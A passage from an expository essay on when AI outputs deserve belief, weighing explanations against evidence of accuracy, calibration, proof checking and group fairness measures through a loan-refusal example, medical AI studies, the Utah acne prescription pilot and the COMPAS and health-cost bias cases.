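Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, call the choice between validation and explanation a false dichotomy. They agree that explanations cannot replace trials but think explanations can improve them, for example by revealing a medically implausible model before anyone spends money on testing it. Trials have weaknesses: they are slow and expensive, their participants often differ from ordinary patients, and their results can go out of date. Cinà and colleagues also reject the comparison of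 AI with drugs. They think complex AI tools are more like X-ray machines, which only specialists may operate because users need to understand how the machines can fail.

The comparison with drugs is also limited because a diagnosis is a claim about one patient. A trial of paracetamol shows that it helps patients on average, and a doctor can act on that without believing anything new about the patient in front of her. A trial showing that patients do better when doctors use a diagnostic system is a good reason to use the system, but the system could still be wrong about a particular kind of patient.

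According to some authors, preferring interpretable systems over more accurate ones may be a "lethal prejudice", because less accurate diagnoses lead to deaths. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretability against this charge in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*. Their case is strongest where doctors misread or ignore a black box's recommendations, since patients then don't benefit from its extra accuracy, and weakest where nobody has checked that doctors do better with the interpretable system.

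### Reliable over which cases?

"True most of the time" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which outputs to count. Wu and Zhang's attempt to calm their critics illustrates this. They assumed that 0.36% of men are criminals and that their network flags 89% of criminals and 7% of other men. Among 100,000 men, the results would be as follows.

| | Flagged as criminal | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
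| Criminals | 320 | 40 |
| Everyone else | 6,975 | 92,665 |

The network is right about 92,985 of the 100,000 men, or 93%. But only 320 of the 7,295 men it flags are criminals (4.39%), so more than 95% of its flags are false, even if the network works as well as Wu and Zhang reported. A police officer who believed a flag because the algorithm is "reliable" would usually be wrong. He needs to know how often the network is right when it flags somebody.

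The same problem arises with groups of people. Suppose the bank's model is right for 94% of 900 salaried applicants and 54% of 100 self-employed ones. It is right for 90% of all applicants, but if the woman is self-employed, her refusal deserves little more belief than a coin toss. The officer could look at a narrower group, such as self-employed people who recently moved and applied through a comparison website, but if the bank has seen only four of them, he can learn almost nothing from their results. Philosophers call the problem of choosing the right group the generality problem, and they have no agreed solution.

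Durán accepts that an algorithm may be reliable only locally. He gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. It had some success in the United States, but when hospitals in South Korea and Denmark tried it, only a fraction of its outputs came close to the local doctors' judgement. (The mismatch doesn't show who was right, but it gave those doctors little reason to defer to the system.)

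An output's reliability also depends on the question it is used to answer. In another of Durán's examples, a network predicted that pneumonia patients with asthma were at low risk. This was statistically accurate because hospitals gave these patients more intensive care than others. The network could therefore reliably predict outcomes under the usual treatment, but not which patients could do without it. A doctor who read "low risk" as "needs less care" would have endangered patients with asthma.

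A new kind of case may not belong to any group that anyone has tested. Defining reliability as a tendency extends it to future cases, but the evidence for the tendency still comes from past ones. Durán says that an algorithm stops being reliable if its failures persist, but that judgment comes too late for the people whose cases revealed the failures.

An explanation can sometimes help in a new case. Cinà and colleagues describe a clinician who sees that an AI has treated as harmless certain laboratory results that she finds worrying. She then has a reason to set the output aside for this patient, however accurate the system is on average. Cinà and colleagues think this works better for medical records, where each value has a clear meaning, than for images, where a highlighted area doesn't show what the system recognised there. In the trial with a biased model, clinicians had only heatmaps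 as explanations, and most missed the fault.

### How can a user know that a system is reliable?

Loan officers at two banks could read the same impressive brochure and see equally tidy explanations, even though only one bank's model is reliable. By Durán's definition, only the officer with the reliable model is justified in believing its outputs, but neither officer can tell which of them that is.

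A reliabilist can accept that people may be justified in a belief without knowing that they are, just as they can be healthy without knowing it. But an officer deciding whether to believe a refusal needs evidence he can use, which Durán's indicators are meant to provide. If his justification depends on evidence he has seen, the theory departs somewhat from its original claim that what matters is whether the algorithm is reliable. He doesn't have to see inside the model, but he does have to see the test results or hear from someone competent who has.

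Durán admits that people cannot always access the indicators, and he leaves open how to weigh them when they conflict. The indicators conflicted for the face network, which had good test results but no support from criminology. The developers and the bank usually have the best access, but they also have an interest in the model looking good.

Evidence of reliability can be misleading. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (Baltes, Speith and colleagues, 2025) uses a distinction from philosophy between justified trust, which rests on good evidence, and well-grounded trust, which matches how trustworthy the system is. Someone who trusts a system because she has read excellent performance reports may be justified, but if the reports are forged, her trust is not well grounded. Trust can also be well grounded without being justified, as when someone guesses and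 happens to trust the system exactly as much as it deserves. An officer's trust needs to be both justified and well grounded, and Durán's definition alone ensures neither.

### Reasons owed to the person affected

Even if the officer is fully justified in believing that a refusal is correct, the bank may still owe the applicant a reason. *"Just" accuracy?* argues, against London, that fair procedure demands explainability when AI helps to allocate medical resources. A patient who loses a place in intensive care can reasonably ask on what basis the hospital chose, and telling her that the system is usually right does not answer that question.

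The loan applicant is in a similar position, though less is at stake. She has nothing to dispute if the bank tells her only that its model is right for 94% of applicants, but if it tells her that the model counted a missed payment against her, she can show that she paid on time. She could also object that the model used information a bank should not use, even if its prediction is true. To make either objection, she needs the bank to give her the real reasons for the prediction, not merely plausible ones.

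None of this refutes reliabilism, which is a theory of when to believe an output. Whether the bank has treated the applicant fairly is a separate question, and accuracy could settle it only if the bank owed her nothing more than a correct decision. The duty also falls on the bank, which chose the model and can decline to use one whose decisions it cannot explain.

### Trusting or monitoring

A transparent model lets the officer check how it reaches its outputs, while evidence that it is reliable gives him a reason not to check. Ferrario and Loi define trust as reliance with little or no monitoring, so they see this as a choice between checking and trusting. Baltes and colleagues connect their view to a philosophical idea that trust involves the possibility of betrayal. Somebody who watches another person's every move may be disappointed by them but cannot be betrayed. Similarly, an officer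 who reads every explanation is monitoring the model rather than trusting it.

Part of this dispute is about what "trust" means. In an influential 1995 definition from psychology, Mayer and colleagues describe trust as willingness to be vulnerable to another party, whether or not one can monitor that party. By that definition, the officer can read every explanation and still trust the model, as long as he accepts the risk that it may be wrong.

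If the officer reads explanations for his first 200 cases, finds them sensible, and then stops reading them, explanations have led to trust in Ferrario and Loi's sense. But his justification for stopping is the record of those 200 cases, which is evidence that the model tends to behave well. The record is much stronger evidence if he also knows how many of the 200 outputs were right. Explanations used this way support a reliabilist justification rather than compete with it.

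Ferrario and Loi expect explanations to support the public's trust indirectly, but that depends on a bank's officers using the explanations to catch errors. Explanations improved decisions only a little in Haag's meta-analysis, so a bank would have to show that its own officers are an exception.

### When a willing expert gives up explaining

Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025) argue in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* that people sometimes have to trust an AI because explanation can fail even when everyone involved is honest, motivated and able to communicate perfectly. They represent each person's knowledge as a network of connected concepts. To explain something new, the explainer has to find a concept the listener already has and build a path from it to the new idea.

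Explaining is difficult because the explainer doesn't know which concepts they share with the listener. An engineer might want to explain to a doctor a diagnostic model that combines the votes of many decision trees. A good place to start would be second opinions, which doctors are used to seeking, but the engineer may begin with the mathematics and run out of time.

In the simplest version of the model, every concept in the explainer's network connects to every other, and the explainer tries them one at a time. If the network has N concepts and the listener shares K of them, the expected number of attempts before one succeeds is

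N / (K + 1)

An explainer with 300 concepts, two of which the listener shares, needs about 100 attempts on average to find a shared one. With nine shared concepts the average falls to 30, and with 29 it falls to 10. If the overlap stays the same, greater expertise makes the search longer because the explainer has more concepts to try. Truong and colleagues conclude that the knowledge that makes an AI valuable also makes it harder to explain.

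Each attempt takes time, and each failure suggests that the two have less common ground than they had hoped. Suppose they start with no idea how much they share and consider every amount equally likely. The first attempt then has a one in two chance of success. If it fails, the second has a one in three chance, then the third one in four, and so on. (These fractions follow from the model's assumptions; the formula Truong and colleagues print for the second attempt gives a very slightly lower figure.) If understanding is worth 20 minutes of the doctor's time and each attempt takes three, the fifth attempt has an expected value of 3.3 minutes and is still worth making. The sixth is worth only 2.9 minutes, so the two should stop, even though they may share a concept that would have worked.

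Truong and colleagues describe explanation as "sometimes impossible", but their model shows only that giving up on it can be rational. If the explainer and listener share any concept, an explainer who kept trying would eventually find it. The model's explainer also tries concepts without asking the listener what she knows, though a good teacher would ask. A language model can ask too, and it can make many attempts quickly, although the listener still has to follow them.

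An output does not deserve belief just because explaining it would take too much effort. A doctor could decline to use it. Truong and colleagues call trust an inferior substitute for understanding, because a person who accepts a result without understanding it cannot adapt it or apply it elsewhere. They also warn that people may settle for fluent but spurious explanations. They recommend that AI systems build verifiable records of reliability in particular fields, much as calculators have, which is the evidence a reliabilist wants.

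### Proofs that a machine can check

In mathematics, a person can be justified in believing an AI's output without understanding how the AI found it or knowing how often the AI is right. In early November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem about the limits of quantum computers. According to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026), the company's research system, which ran an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The proof shows that, for most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about data by reading exponentially less of it than an ordinary computer must.

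Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (November 2026) that the conjecture's proof has a certificate from Lean, a proof checker. Lean requires the theorem and its proof to be written in a formal language in which every step must follow by fixed rules from axioms, definitions or earlier results. A small core program then checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. Durán and Formanek note that a mathematical proof is surveyable if it is finite and somebody can check it in finite time. A proof checker can check proofs that would exhaust a human reader.

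When Lean checks a proof, it doesn't matter whether the author is honest, competent or even trying to find the truth. Suppose a model produces 100 attempted proofs and 99 are wrong. Lean rejects the 99, and the one it accepts is no weaker for having come from an unreliable source. This is awkward for Durán's definition, under which an output is justified only if a reliable algorithm produced it. He could reply that the algorithm is the model and the checker together, but then all the reliability comes from the checker, and nobody needs to examine the model.

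Some trust is still necessary. The checker's core program has to work correctly, the proof must not rely on an extra assumption that someone has slipped in, and the formal statement has to mean the same as the original conjecture, because the checker would also accept a valid proof of a different theorem. These three things are much smaller to examine than a long proof, and people other than the proof's author can examine them.

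A certificate establishes that a theorem is true without showing why. In this case, Aaronson also reported that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. The theorem would have deserved belief without their understanding, but that understanding may help them prove other things, a benefit that Truong and colleagues say trust cannot provide.

Most AI outputs have no such check, because nobody can state what would make them correct in a form that a machine can test. Whether a scan shows cancer depends on the patient's body, not on axioms, and finding out may require a biopsy. An essay's argument can be valid and still rest on a false claim about history. Computer programs come closer because developers can test them, but tests cover only some of the situations in which a program will run, and a full proof requires a precise statement of everything the program should do. A prediction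 can't be checked until the outcome is known, and if a bank refuses a loan, nobody will learn whether the applicant would have repaid it.

A proof checker could confirm that the bank's software applied its lending rules exactly as written to the woman's file. It would give the same result even if the missed payment in the file belonged to somebody else.

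## What does evidence of accuracy add?

Most AI outputs have no proof checker, so the best evidence of whether one is right is usually how often similar outputs have been right. Developers set aside some of their data before training a model, run the finished model on those cases and count its correct answers. If the seller of the bank's model advertises 90% accuracy, the figure applies to a particular task, population and period. If, for example, the task was to predict which of the bank's 2023 borrowers would default within two years, the figure is not evidence about who will pay late, about another bank's customers or, strictly speaking, about anyone who applies next year.

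### Why most of an accurate model's refusals can be wrong

An accuracy figure also combines sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is the share of future defaulters whom the model flags as bad risks, and specificity is the share of applicants who would repay that it doesn't flag. But as with the face network, the officer needs to know what share of flagged applicants would default, which depends heavily on how common default is.

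Suppose the model has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1,000 people apply.

| | If half would default | If 5% would default |
|---|---|---|
| Would default | 500 | 50 |
| Would default, and the model flags them | 450 | 45 |
| Would repay | 500 | 950 |
| Would repay, but the model flags them | 50 | 95 |
| All flagged applicants | 500 | 140 |
| Share of flagged applicants who would default | 90% | 32% |

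In general, if s is the sensitivity, t the specificity and p the proportion of applicants who would default, the share in the last row is

s × p / (s × p + (1 − t) × (1 − p))

The model is right about 900 of the 1,000 applicants in both columns. In the second column, it correctly flags 45 of the 50 people who would not repay, but it also flags 95 of the 950 who would, so most of its 140 flags are wrong. Its favourable answers are much more reliable, since 855 of the 860 people it doesn't flag would repay. Even so, its overall accuracy of 90% is lower than the 95% the bank would achieve by approving everyone.

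No explanation of a single refusal shows any of this. The bank could send 140 letters, each correctly naming three factors that led to the refusal, and 95 of them would go to people who would have repaid.

The bank can make its flags more reliable by flagging only the applicants who look most likely to default. Suppose a stricter cut-off lowers sensitivity to 60% and raises specificity to 98%. If 50 of 1,000 applicants would default, the model then flags 30 defaulters and 19 people who would repay, so 61% of its flags are right. However, it now misses 20 defaulters instead of 5. Which cut-off is better depends on how bad a default is compared with a wrongful refusal, which the bank has to judge for itself.

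### Calibration

Many models estimate a probability instead of answering yes or no. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. When a calibrated model gives each applicant in a group a 20% chance of default, about 20% of the group default. The table compares two imaginary models that divide 1,000 applicants into groups of the same size.

| Stated chance of default | Applicants | Defaults, calibrated model | Defaults, overconfident model |
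|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 700 | 7 (1%) | 14 (2%) |
| 6% | 200 | 12 (6%) | 16 (8%) |
| 20% | 80 | 16 (20%) | 12 (15%) |
| 75% | 20 | 15 (75%) | 8 (40%) |

Both models correctly predict 50 defaults in total. But if the bank refuses everyone in the bottom row, it denies loans to 5 good customers with the calibrated model and 12 with the overconfident one. An officer who sees only "75%" can't tell which model he has, so he needs the table or someone who has checked it.

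Calibration isn't enough by itself. A model that gives every loan applicant a 5% chance of default is perfectly calibrated if 5% of them default, but it doesn't help a bank choose between them.

### Do people make good use of confidence scores?

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) describes an early experiment that compared confidence scores directly with explanations. The 72 participants guessed whether individuals in US census data earned more than $50,000, and could then switch to a model's prediction. They gained 5 cents for each correct final answer and lost 2 cents for each wrong one. Some also learned how many times out of ten the model was right about similar individuals, and the researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

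People who saw the model's confidence scores relied on it more when its confidence was above 80%, while those who did not see them relied on it about equally often regardless of its confidence. The pattern was the same when participants had to choose whether to let the model decide before seeing its prediction.

In a second experiment, nine more people saw a bar chart of how strongly each attribute had pushed the prediction up or down. They switched about as often as people who had seen neither a chart nor a score, and no more often when the model was confident. The chart could have warned them when the model was unsure, since no attribute may stand out in those cases. But each of the three groups compared had only nine people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the charts.

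Even the confidence scores did not make people's final answers more accurate. The model was right in 75% of the cases, and the participants were right in about 65% on their own. The cases that were hard for the model were also hard for the participants, so when a low score led them to doubt the model, they had no better answer of their own. Zhang and colleagues suggest that scores would help more where the person knows things that the model does not. A loan officer who has met the applicant might know such things.

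*When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) reports a less encouraging result. Participants saw a model's confidence in each prediction along with its overall accuracy. Higher confidence made people think a prediction was more likely to be correct, but had no reliable effect on whether they followed it. The two studies' results may differ because people in the earlier experiment saw one model's confidence go up and down, which makes a low score easier to notice. Rechkemmer and Yin instead gave some people a more confident model and others a less confident one.

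Language models can state their confidence in words, but finding out whether "I'm 90% sure" means anything requires collecting many such answers and counting how many are right. In experiments published in 2025, Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of language models' answers when they saw the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers reworded the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, people got better at judging which answers were right.

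### Advertised and observed accuracy

Users often know both a model's advertised accuracy and the accuracy they have seen in use. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how people weigh the two. In their first experiment, 1,994 people used a model to help predict whether speed daters would want to see their dates again. Some learned that the model had been 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate in an earlier test, and others got no figure. After 20 predictions, everyone learned that the model had been right on 80% of them.

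The accuracy figures were true. The researchers had built four models that had these accuracies on 500 other cases but gave identical answers to the 40 questions in the experiment. People therefore relied to different degrees on the same outputs, depending on the stated accuracy.

The advertised figure still mattered after people had seen the model at work, but less than before. In a follow-up experiment, it had an effect when people had seen the model get everything right, but almost none when they had seen it get only 55% right. Relying on observed accuracy is sensible up to a point, since a seller's test may not resemble the user's cases. But 20 cases are too few for a precise estimate. A model that gets 16 of 20 right could have a true accuracy of anywhere from about 56% to 94%. Rechkemmer and Yin also found that people gave a lot of weight to accuracy observed in a small number of trials,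 and they call this potentially irrational.

People also seem to compare the model with themselves. An exploratory analysis by Yin and colleagues suggests that people trusted the model more after learning that it had outperformed them, unless it had fallen far short of its advertised accuracy. This comparison misleads people who misjudge their own ability. In a loan prediction task, He and Buijsman tried explaining a system's accuracy through familiar analogies, but this did not lead people to rely on the system appropriately. The researchers think people used it too little because they overestimated how well they could do the task alone. A bank that tells its loan officers how accurate the model is should probably also tell them how accurate they are.

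### When people would rather have accuracy than an explanation

In February 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry considered whether AI systems should provide explanations even if that makes them less accurate (Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues, *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, 2021). Each jury had 18 members, chosen to resemble the population of England, who spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing four scenarios. In each scenario they chose between a system that gave a full explanation but was less accurate than a human expert, one that gave a partial explanation and was as accurate as the expert, and one that gave no explanation but was more accurate than the expert.

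| Votes out of 36 | Full explanation, least accurate | Partial explanation | No explanation, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation | 15 | 13 | 8 |

In health care, the jurors put accuracy first by a wide margin. One group discussing kidneys reasoned that "when you win the lottery you just need to know that you won". In the other two scenarios, jurors wanted explanations to help people improve their chances next time and to let somebody notice and challenge bias. In criminal justice, the fully explained system got the most votes, but only 42% of them. One juror thought accuracy mattered less there because the data were so subjective. This is a good point, since accurately predicting a doubtful measure of reoffending isn't very useful.

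The health scenarios may have had an advantage because their witnesses included a patient waiting for a kidney. The witnesses for the other scenarios were people who would use the systems, such as recruitment agency staff, rather than people who would be assessed by them. Yin and colleagues also cite an experiment on predicting reoffending in which people choosing between models paid more attention to stated accuracy than to transparency. That result seems inconsistent with the jurors' votes on criminal justice.

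The Royal Society concluded from the juries that a black box may sometimes be acceptable if someone can verify that it is more accurate than the explainable alternative. The organisers gave the jurors each system's accuracy as a fact, and chose the levels to make the choice clear, but a patient or a bank customer normally has to rely on somebody's test. The system that is more accurate in the test may not be more accurate in use.

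### How a good score can mislead

Yin and colleagues warn that a model's test data may differ greatly from the cases it is later used on, as happened with the face classifier that Bowyer and colleagues built.

Good test results can also become outdated when conditions change, even if the model stays the same. Suppose a recession doubles the default rate from 5% to 10%, while the model's sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%. Out of 1,000 applicants, it now flags 90 who would default and 90 who would repay, so half of its flags are correct, up from about a third. But it also misses 10 defaulters instead of 5, and if it was calibrated before the recession, its estimates are now too low on average. Overall accuracy is still 90%, so a manager who watches only that number would miss these changes.

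Rare but serious mistakes are even harder to measure. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so a medical system that is right 99% of the time might make only trivial errors, or it might miss one cancer in every hundred patients. Even if a system has made no serious mistakes in n independent cases, its true rate of serious mistakes could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 cases without a serious mistake, the rate could still be 1 in 100. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 such cases.

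Finally, an accuracy figure describes a group, but the officer is deciding about one applicant. A confidence score narrows the group to applicants with similar estimates, but they may still differ in ways the model doesn't record. If the woman has just signed a contract for a better-paid job, the figure for people with her score fits her less well.

Explanations help most when a test score is misleading. LIME, for example, revealed the irrelevant words behind the high score of a model that sorted messages about religion. Zhang and colleagues contrast their income model with the classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow. An explanation could reveal this reliance on snow because it affected the whole model. The income model may have had no such obvious flaw, so its explanations did little to help people decide which predictions to doubt. On this evidence, explanations are more useful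 to a developer deciding whether to believe a test score than to an officer deciding whether to believe one output.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

A pilot programme in Utah shows how an authority can give a system more independence in stages while its record is still short. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the state approved an AI from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne. According to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026), the app photographs the patient's face, asks for a medical history and calculates how severe the acne is. The app refers severe or complex cases to a doctor. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) adds that it treats only adults, offers no oral drugs and can choose only from pre-approved treatment pathways.

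| Stage | Patients | What physicians do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | Approve each prescription before the patient receives it |
| 2 | 500 | Review prescriptions daily, after the AI has issued them |
| 3 | Later patients | Review a sample every week |

The limits on patients and drugs probably protect patients as much as the reviews do. The wrong cream for mild acne rarely does serious harm, so the state can accept more uncertainty about the error rate than it could for chemotherapy. An earlier Utah pilot let an AI renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including ones for diabetes and depression. According to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), physicians in that pilot were to review the output for the first 250 patients, even though a doctor had already chosen the drug.

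The early stages can detect frequent mistakes but not rare ones. If physicians find nothing seriously wrong in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of serious mistakes could still be about 3%. After 500 more clean cases, it could still be about 0.5%. In the third stage, the chance of finding a rare mistake depends on how many prescriptions physicians check. If they checked 50 a week and one in every 1,000 was dangerous, they would encounter one about every 20 weeks.

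Nolla Health says that licensed clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. This is useful evidence, but it comes from the company and measures agreement, not whether patients' skin improved. Agreement can be high because the AI is good, because most patients with mild acne need much the same cream, or because clinicians who see a recommendation tend to accept it. Physicians in the first stage could reduce that tendency by writing down their own choice before looking at the AI's.

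State approval is also weaker evidence than patients may assume. The Utah Department of Commerce's agreement with the company, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), relaxes certain state rules for twelve months but states that this is not an endorsement of the technology. It also forbids the company from disclaiming liability for harm in its terms of service. Law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot does not settle whether the app is a medical device that needs federal review before going on the market.

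The physicians' reviews will provide much better evidence than an explanation attached to each prescription would. But an overall agreement rate could stay above 96% even if the app regularly misjudged acne on dark skin, as long as few of its patients had dark skin.

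## What does a check for fairness add?

A model can be accurate, come with faithful explanations and still treat one group of people worse than another. Suppose the bank's model is right about 172 of 200 applicants, and every refusal letter lists the factors that really led to the refusal. The applicants belong to two groups of 100. Among those who would repay, the model refuses 20% in Group A and 5% in Group B. The letters don't reveal this unfairness, because each one describes a single refusal and the unfairness appears only when the groups are compared.

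### Three ways to compare groups

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines several measures of fairness between groups. Applied to loans, the main ones are:

- Equal rates of favourable decisions, also known as statistical or demographic parity. The bank approves the same share of each group.
- Equal error rates. Among people who would repay, the model wrongly flags the same share of each group, and among people who would default, it misses the same share of each group.
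- Equal meaning of a score. A flag, or a stated 20% chance of default, goes with the same actual default rate in each group.

The bank's model satisfies only some of these.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Would default | 50 | 20 |
| Would default, and the model flags them | 40 (80%) | 16 (80%) |
| Would repay, but the model flags them | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
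| All flagged applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Share of flagged applicants who would default | 80% | 80% |
| Approved | 50 | 80 |

Flagged applicants are equally likely to default in both groups, and the model catches the same share of defaulters in each. But an applicant who would repay is four times as likely to be refused in Group A as in Group B. The approval rate is 50% in Group A and 80% in Group B, so Group A's rate is 62.5% of Group B's. US employment regulators use a rule of thumb that no group's acceptance rate should be below 80% of the highest group's.

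The conflict follows from arithmetic, so better programming would not remove it. In a group of N applicants, let p be the share who would default, s the share of those defaulters the model flags, and v the share of flagged applicants who would default.

1. The model flags N × p × s defaulters.
2. Defaulters make up a share v of all flags, so there are N × p × s / v flags in total.
3. The other flags, N × p × s × (1 − v) / v of them, fall on people who would repay.
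4. The group contains N × (1 − p) people who would repay, so the share of them whom the model wrongly flags is

f = s × p / (1 − p) × (1 − v) / v

For Group A this gives f = 0.8 × 1 × 0.25 = 0.20, and for Group B it gives f = 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.05. If s and v are the same in both groups but p differs, f must differ too, unless v is 1, meaning the model never flags anyone wrongly.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that the conflict also affects models that give probabilities instead of flags. If a model is calibrated within a group, its probabilities for the group's members add up to the number who default. Let p be the share of a group that defaults, and suppose the model's average estimate is x for people who would repay and y for people who would default, with x and y the same in both groups. Then (1 − p) × x + p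 × y = p in each group. Rearranged, x / (1 − y) = p / (1 − p). The left side is the same for both groups, but the right side differs because their default rates differ, so the conditions can all hold only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

Fixing one inequality therefore creates another. The bank could equalise wrongful refusals by flagging 12 more good applicants in Group B, but then only half of its flags in that group would be correct, and nobody in Group A would be better off. Or it could match approval rates by refusing 35 people in each group. Even if it predicted every default correctly, it would then have to approve 15 defaulters in Group A and refuse 15 good applicants in Group B.

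### Choosing a measure

Chouldechova showed that this arithmetic lay behind a public dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on how likely they are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica called it biased because black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated high risk. COMPAS's maker, Northpointe, replied that the rating meant the same for both groups, since similar shares of high-risk defendants went on to reoffend. Both sets of figures were correct. In data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. At those rates, if a tool's ratings mean the same for both groups and it identifies the same share of reoffenders in each, it must rate black defendants who do not reoffend as high risk about 1.6 times as often as white ones. The actual gap was wider, partly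 because COMPAS also identified a larger share of the black defendants who did reoffend.

The most important measure depends on what happens to the people a model flags. Suppose the bank charged them 6 percentage points more interest instead of refusing them. Good applicants in Group A would then pay on average 6 × (0.20 − 0.05) = 0.9 points more than good applicants in Group B, by a calculation that Chouldechova applies to prison sentences. If the bank instead offered them free debt advice, wrongly flagging someone would do little harm, and missing a defaulter would matter more. Chouldechova thinks equal rates of favourable decisions suit hiring and university admissions but are hard to justify for predicting crime.

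The measures also need different evidence. The bank can calculate approval rates from its own decisions, but for the other two it has to know which of the refused applicants would have repaid, and it usually can't find out. It also has to know which group each applicant belongs to, even if the model never receives that information.

### Predicting costs instead of illness

A check can also give a reassuring result because it uses the wrong outcome. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The algorithm gives each patient a risk score. The health system in the study automatically selects patients above the 97th percentile and refers those above the 55th to their doctors, who consider whether the programme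 would help. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their diagnoses, laboratory results and costs.

Black patients were much sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 26% more chronic illnesses, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. Black patients made up 17.7% of those the algorithm selected automatically, and the researchers calculated that they would have made up 46.5% without the bias.

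The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, not how ill the patient would be. Sicker people generally cost more, but Black patients were less likely to receive treatment, so a Black patient whose care cost $5,000 was on average sicker than a white patient whose care cost the same. A given score corresponded to the same costs for both races, so anyone who checked it against costs would have declared it fair. The bias appeared only when the researchers checked the score against illness. When they and the manufacturer changed the algorithm to predict a combination of costs and health, the bias fell by 86% on one measure.

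A list of influential factors could not have revealed this, because it covers the model's inputs but not what the model predicts. Suppose a patient with diabetes and kidney disease gets a low risk score, and the explanation is that she saw few specialists last year and had no hospital stays. That explanation may be completely faithful, because people with few appointments do tend to cost less. But a nurse would probably take it as a sign of good health. To see the problem, the nurse would have to know that "risk" meant expected spending and that low spending can mean untreated illness.

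The 46.5% figure depends on a judgment that the sickest patients should come first. Health systems assume that these patients benefit most from the programme, but the study compared scores with illness, not benefit. The bank has a similar choice between training its model to predict default, late payment or profit, and a model that predicts profit might favour people who run up late fees.

### What explanations reveal and what they hide

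Many people hope that explanations will expose unfairness. The citizens' jurors who discussed recruitment and criminal justice wanted explanations partly for this reason, and *Beyond XAI* (2023) reports that 26 of 28 sets of AI principles that address explainability also address fairness. Sometimes explanations do help. *Explainable AI is Responsible AI* (2023) describes a study of models that predicted reoffending among juveniles. LIME showed that the models relied largely on static variables, meaning facts about a person that do not change, and the developers could then test ways to reduce the bias. Reliance on such variables is a good reason to suspect unfairness, but developers still need to compare results across groups to measure how much it harms any of them.

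Whether an explanation changes people's judgment of fairness depends on the kind of explanation and on their existing views. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge and colleagues (2019) found that the best way to expose a feature's unfair influence was to show that the prediction would have changed if the defendant had been of another race. But this lowered people's opinion of the system only if they already thought it unfair to use race. General descriptions of how the model worked made people who trusted such systems even more confident that it was fair.

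An explanation is much less likely to expose unfairness when the protected trait is missing from the data. Leaving the trait out is a common strategy, known as "fairness through unawareness", but other information can act as a proxy for it. A postcode can reveal race, and the length of a credit history can reveal age. The recent move in the woman's loan letter could be a proxy too.

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023) tested this with 350 people, who judged whether loan applicants would repay on time. The researchers had deliberately biased the AI models to give favourable predictions to 60% of men and 40% of women. Some participants worked with a model that used gender directly, and others with one that used the applicant's university, which could be a women's college. After ten applicants, the researchers told everyone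 about the bias, and told some of those in the university group which universities were associated with women.

| What participants received | Model used gender | Model used university |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations alone | Noticed more unfairness, but approved fewer women | Noticed no more unfairness, and approved fewer women |
| Disclosure alone | No clear change | Noticed more unfairness if told about the women's colleges, but decided no more fairly |
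| Explanations and disclosure | Approved more women, but the gap between men and women did not clearly shrink | Noticed more unfairness and decided more fairly |

Explanations alone made decisions less equal with both models, even when they helped people see the bias. Goyal and colleagues suggest that people used the explanations to rationalise the model's predictions instead of challenging them. The results for the university model are more relevant to a real bank, because US law forbids lenders to consider gender. With that model, people made fairer decisions when they had explanations and also knew that the model was biased, which they could not have learned from an explanation of a single case. People who had explanations noticed more unfairness even if nobody had told them which universities were associated with women.

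The participants were not loan officers, and the researchers counted neutral answers as agreement with the model, which may have made people look more compliant than they were. The researchers also invented the gender and university data and built the bias into the outcomes as well as the predictions. Answers that followed the bias were therefore more likely to be correct, which is why explanations made people's answers more accurate as well as less equal.

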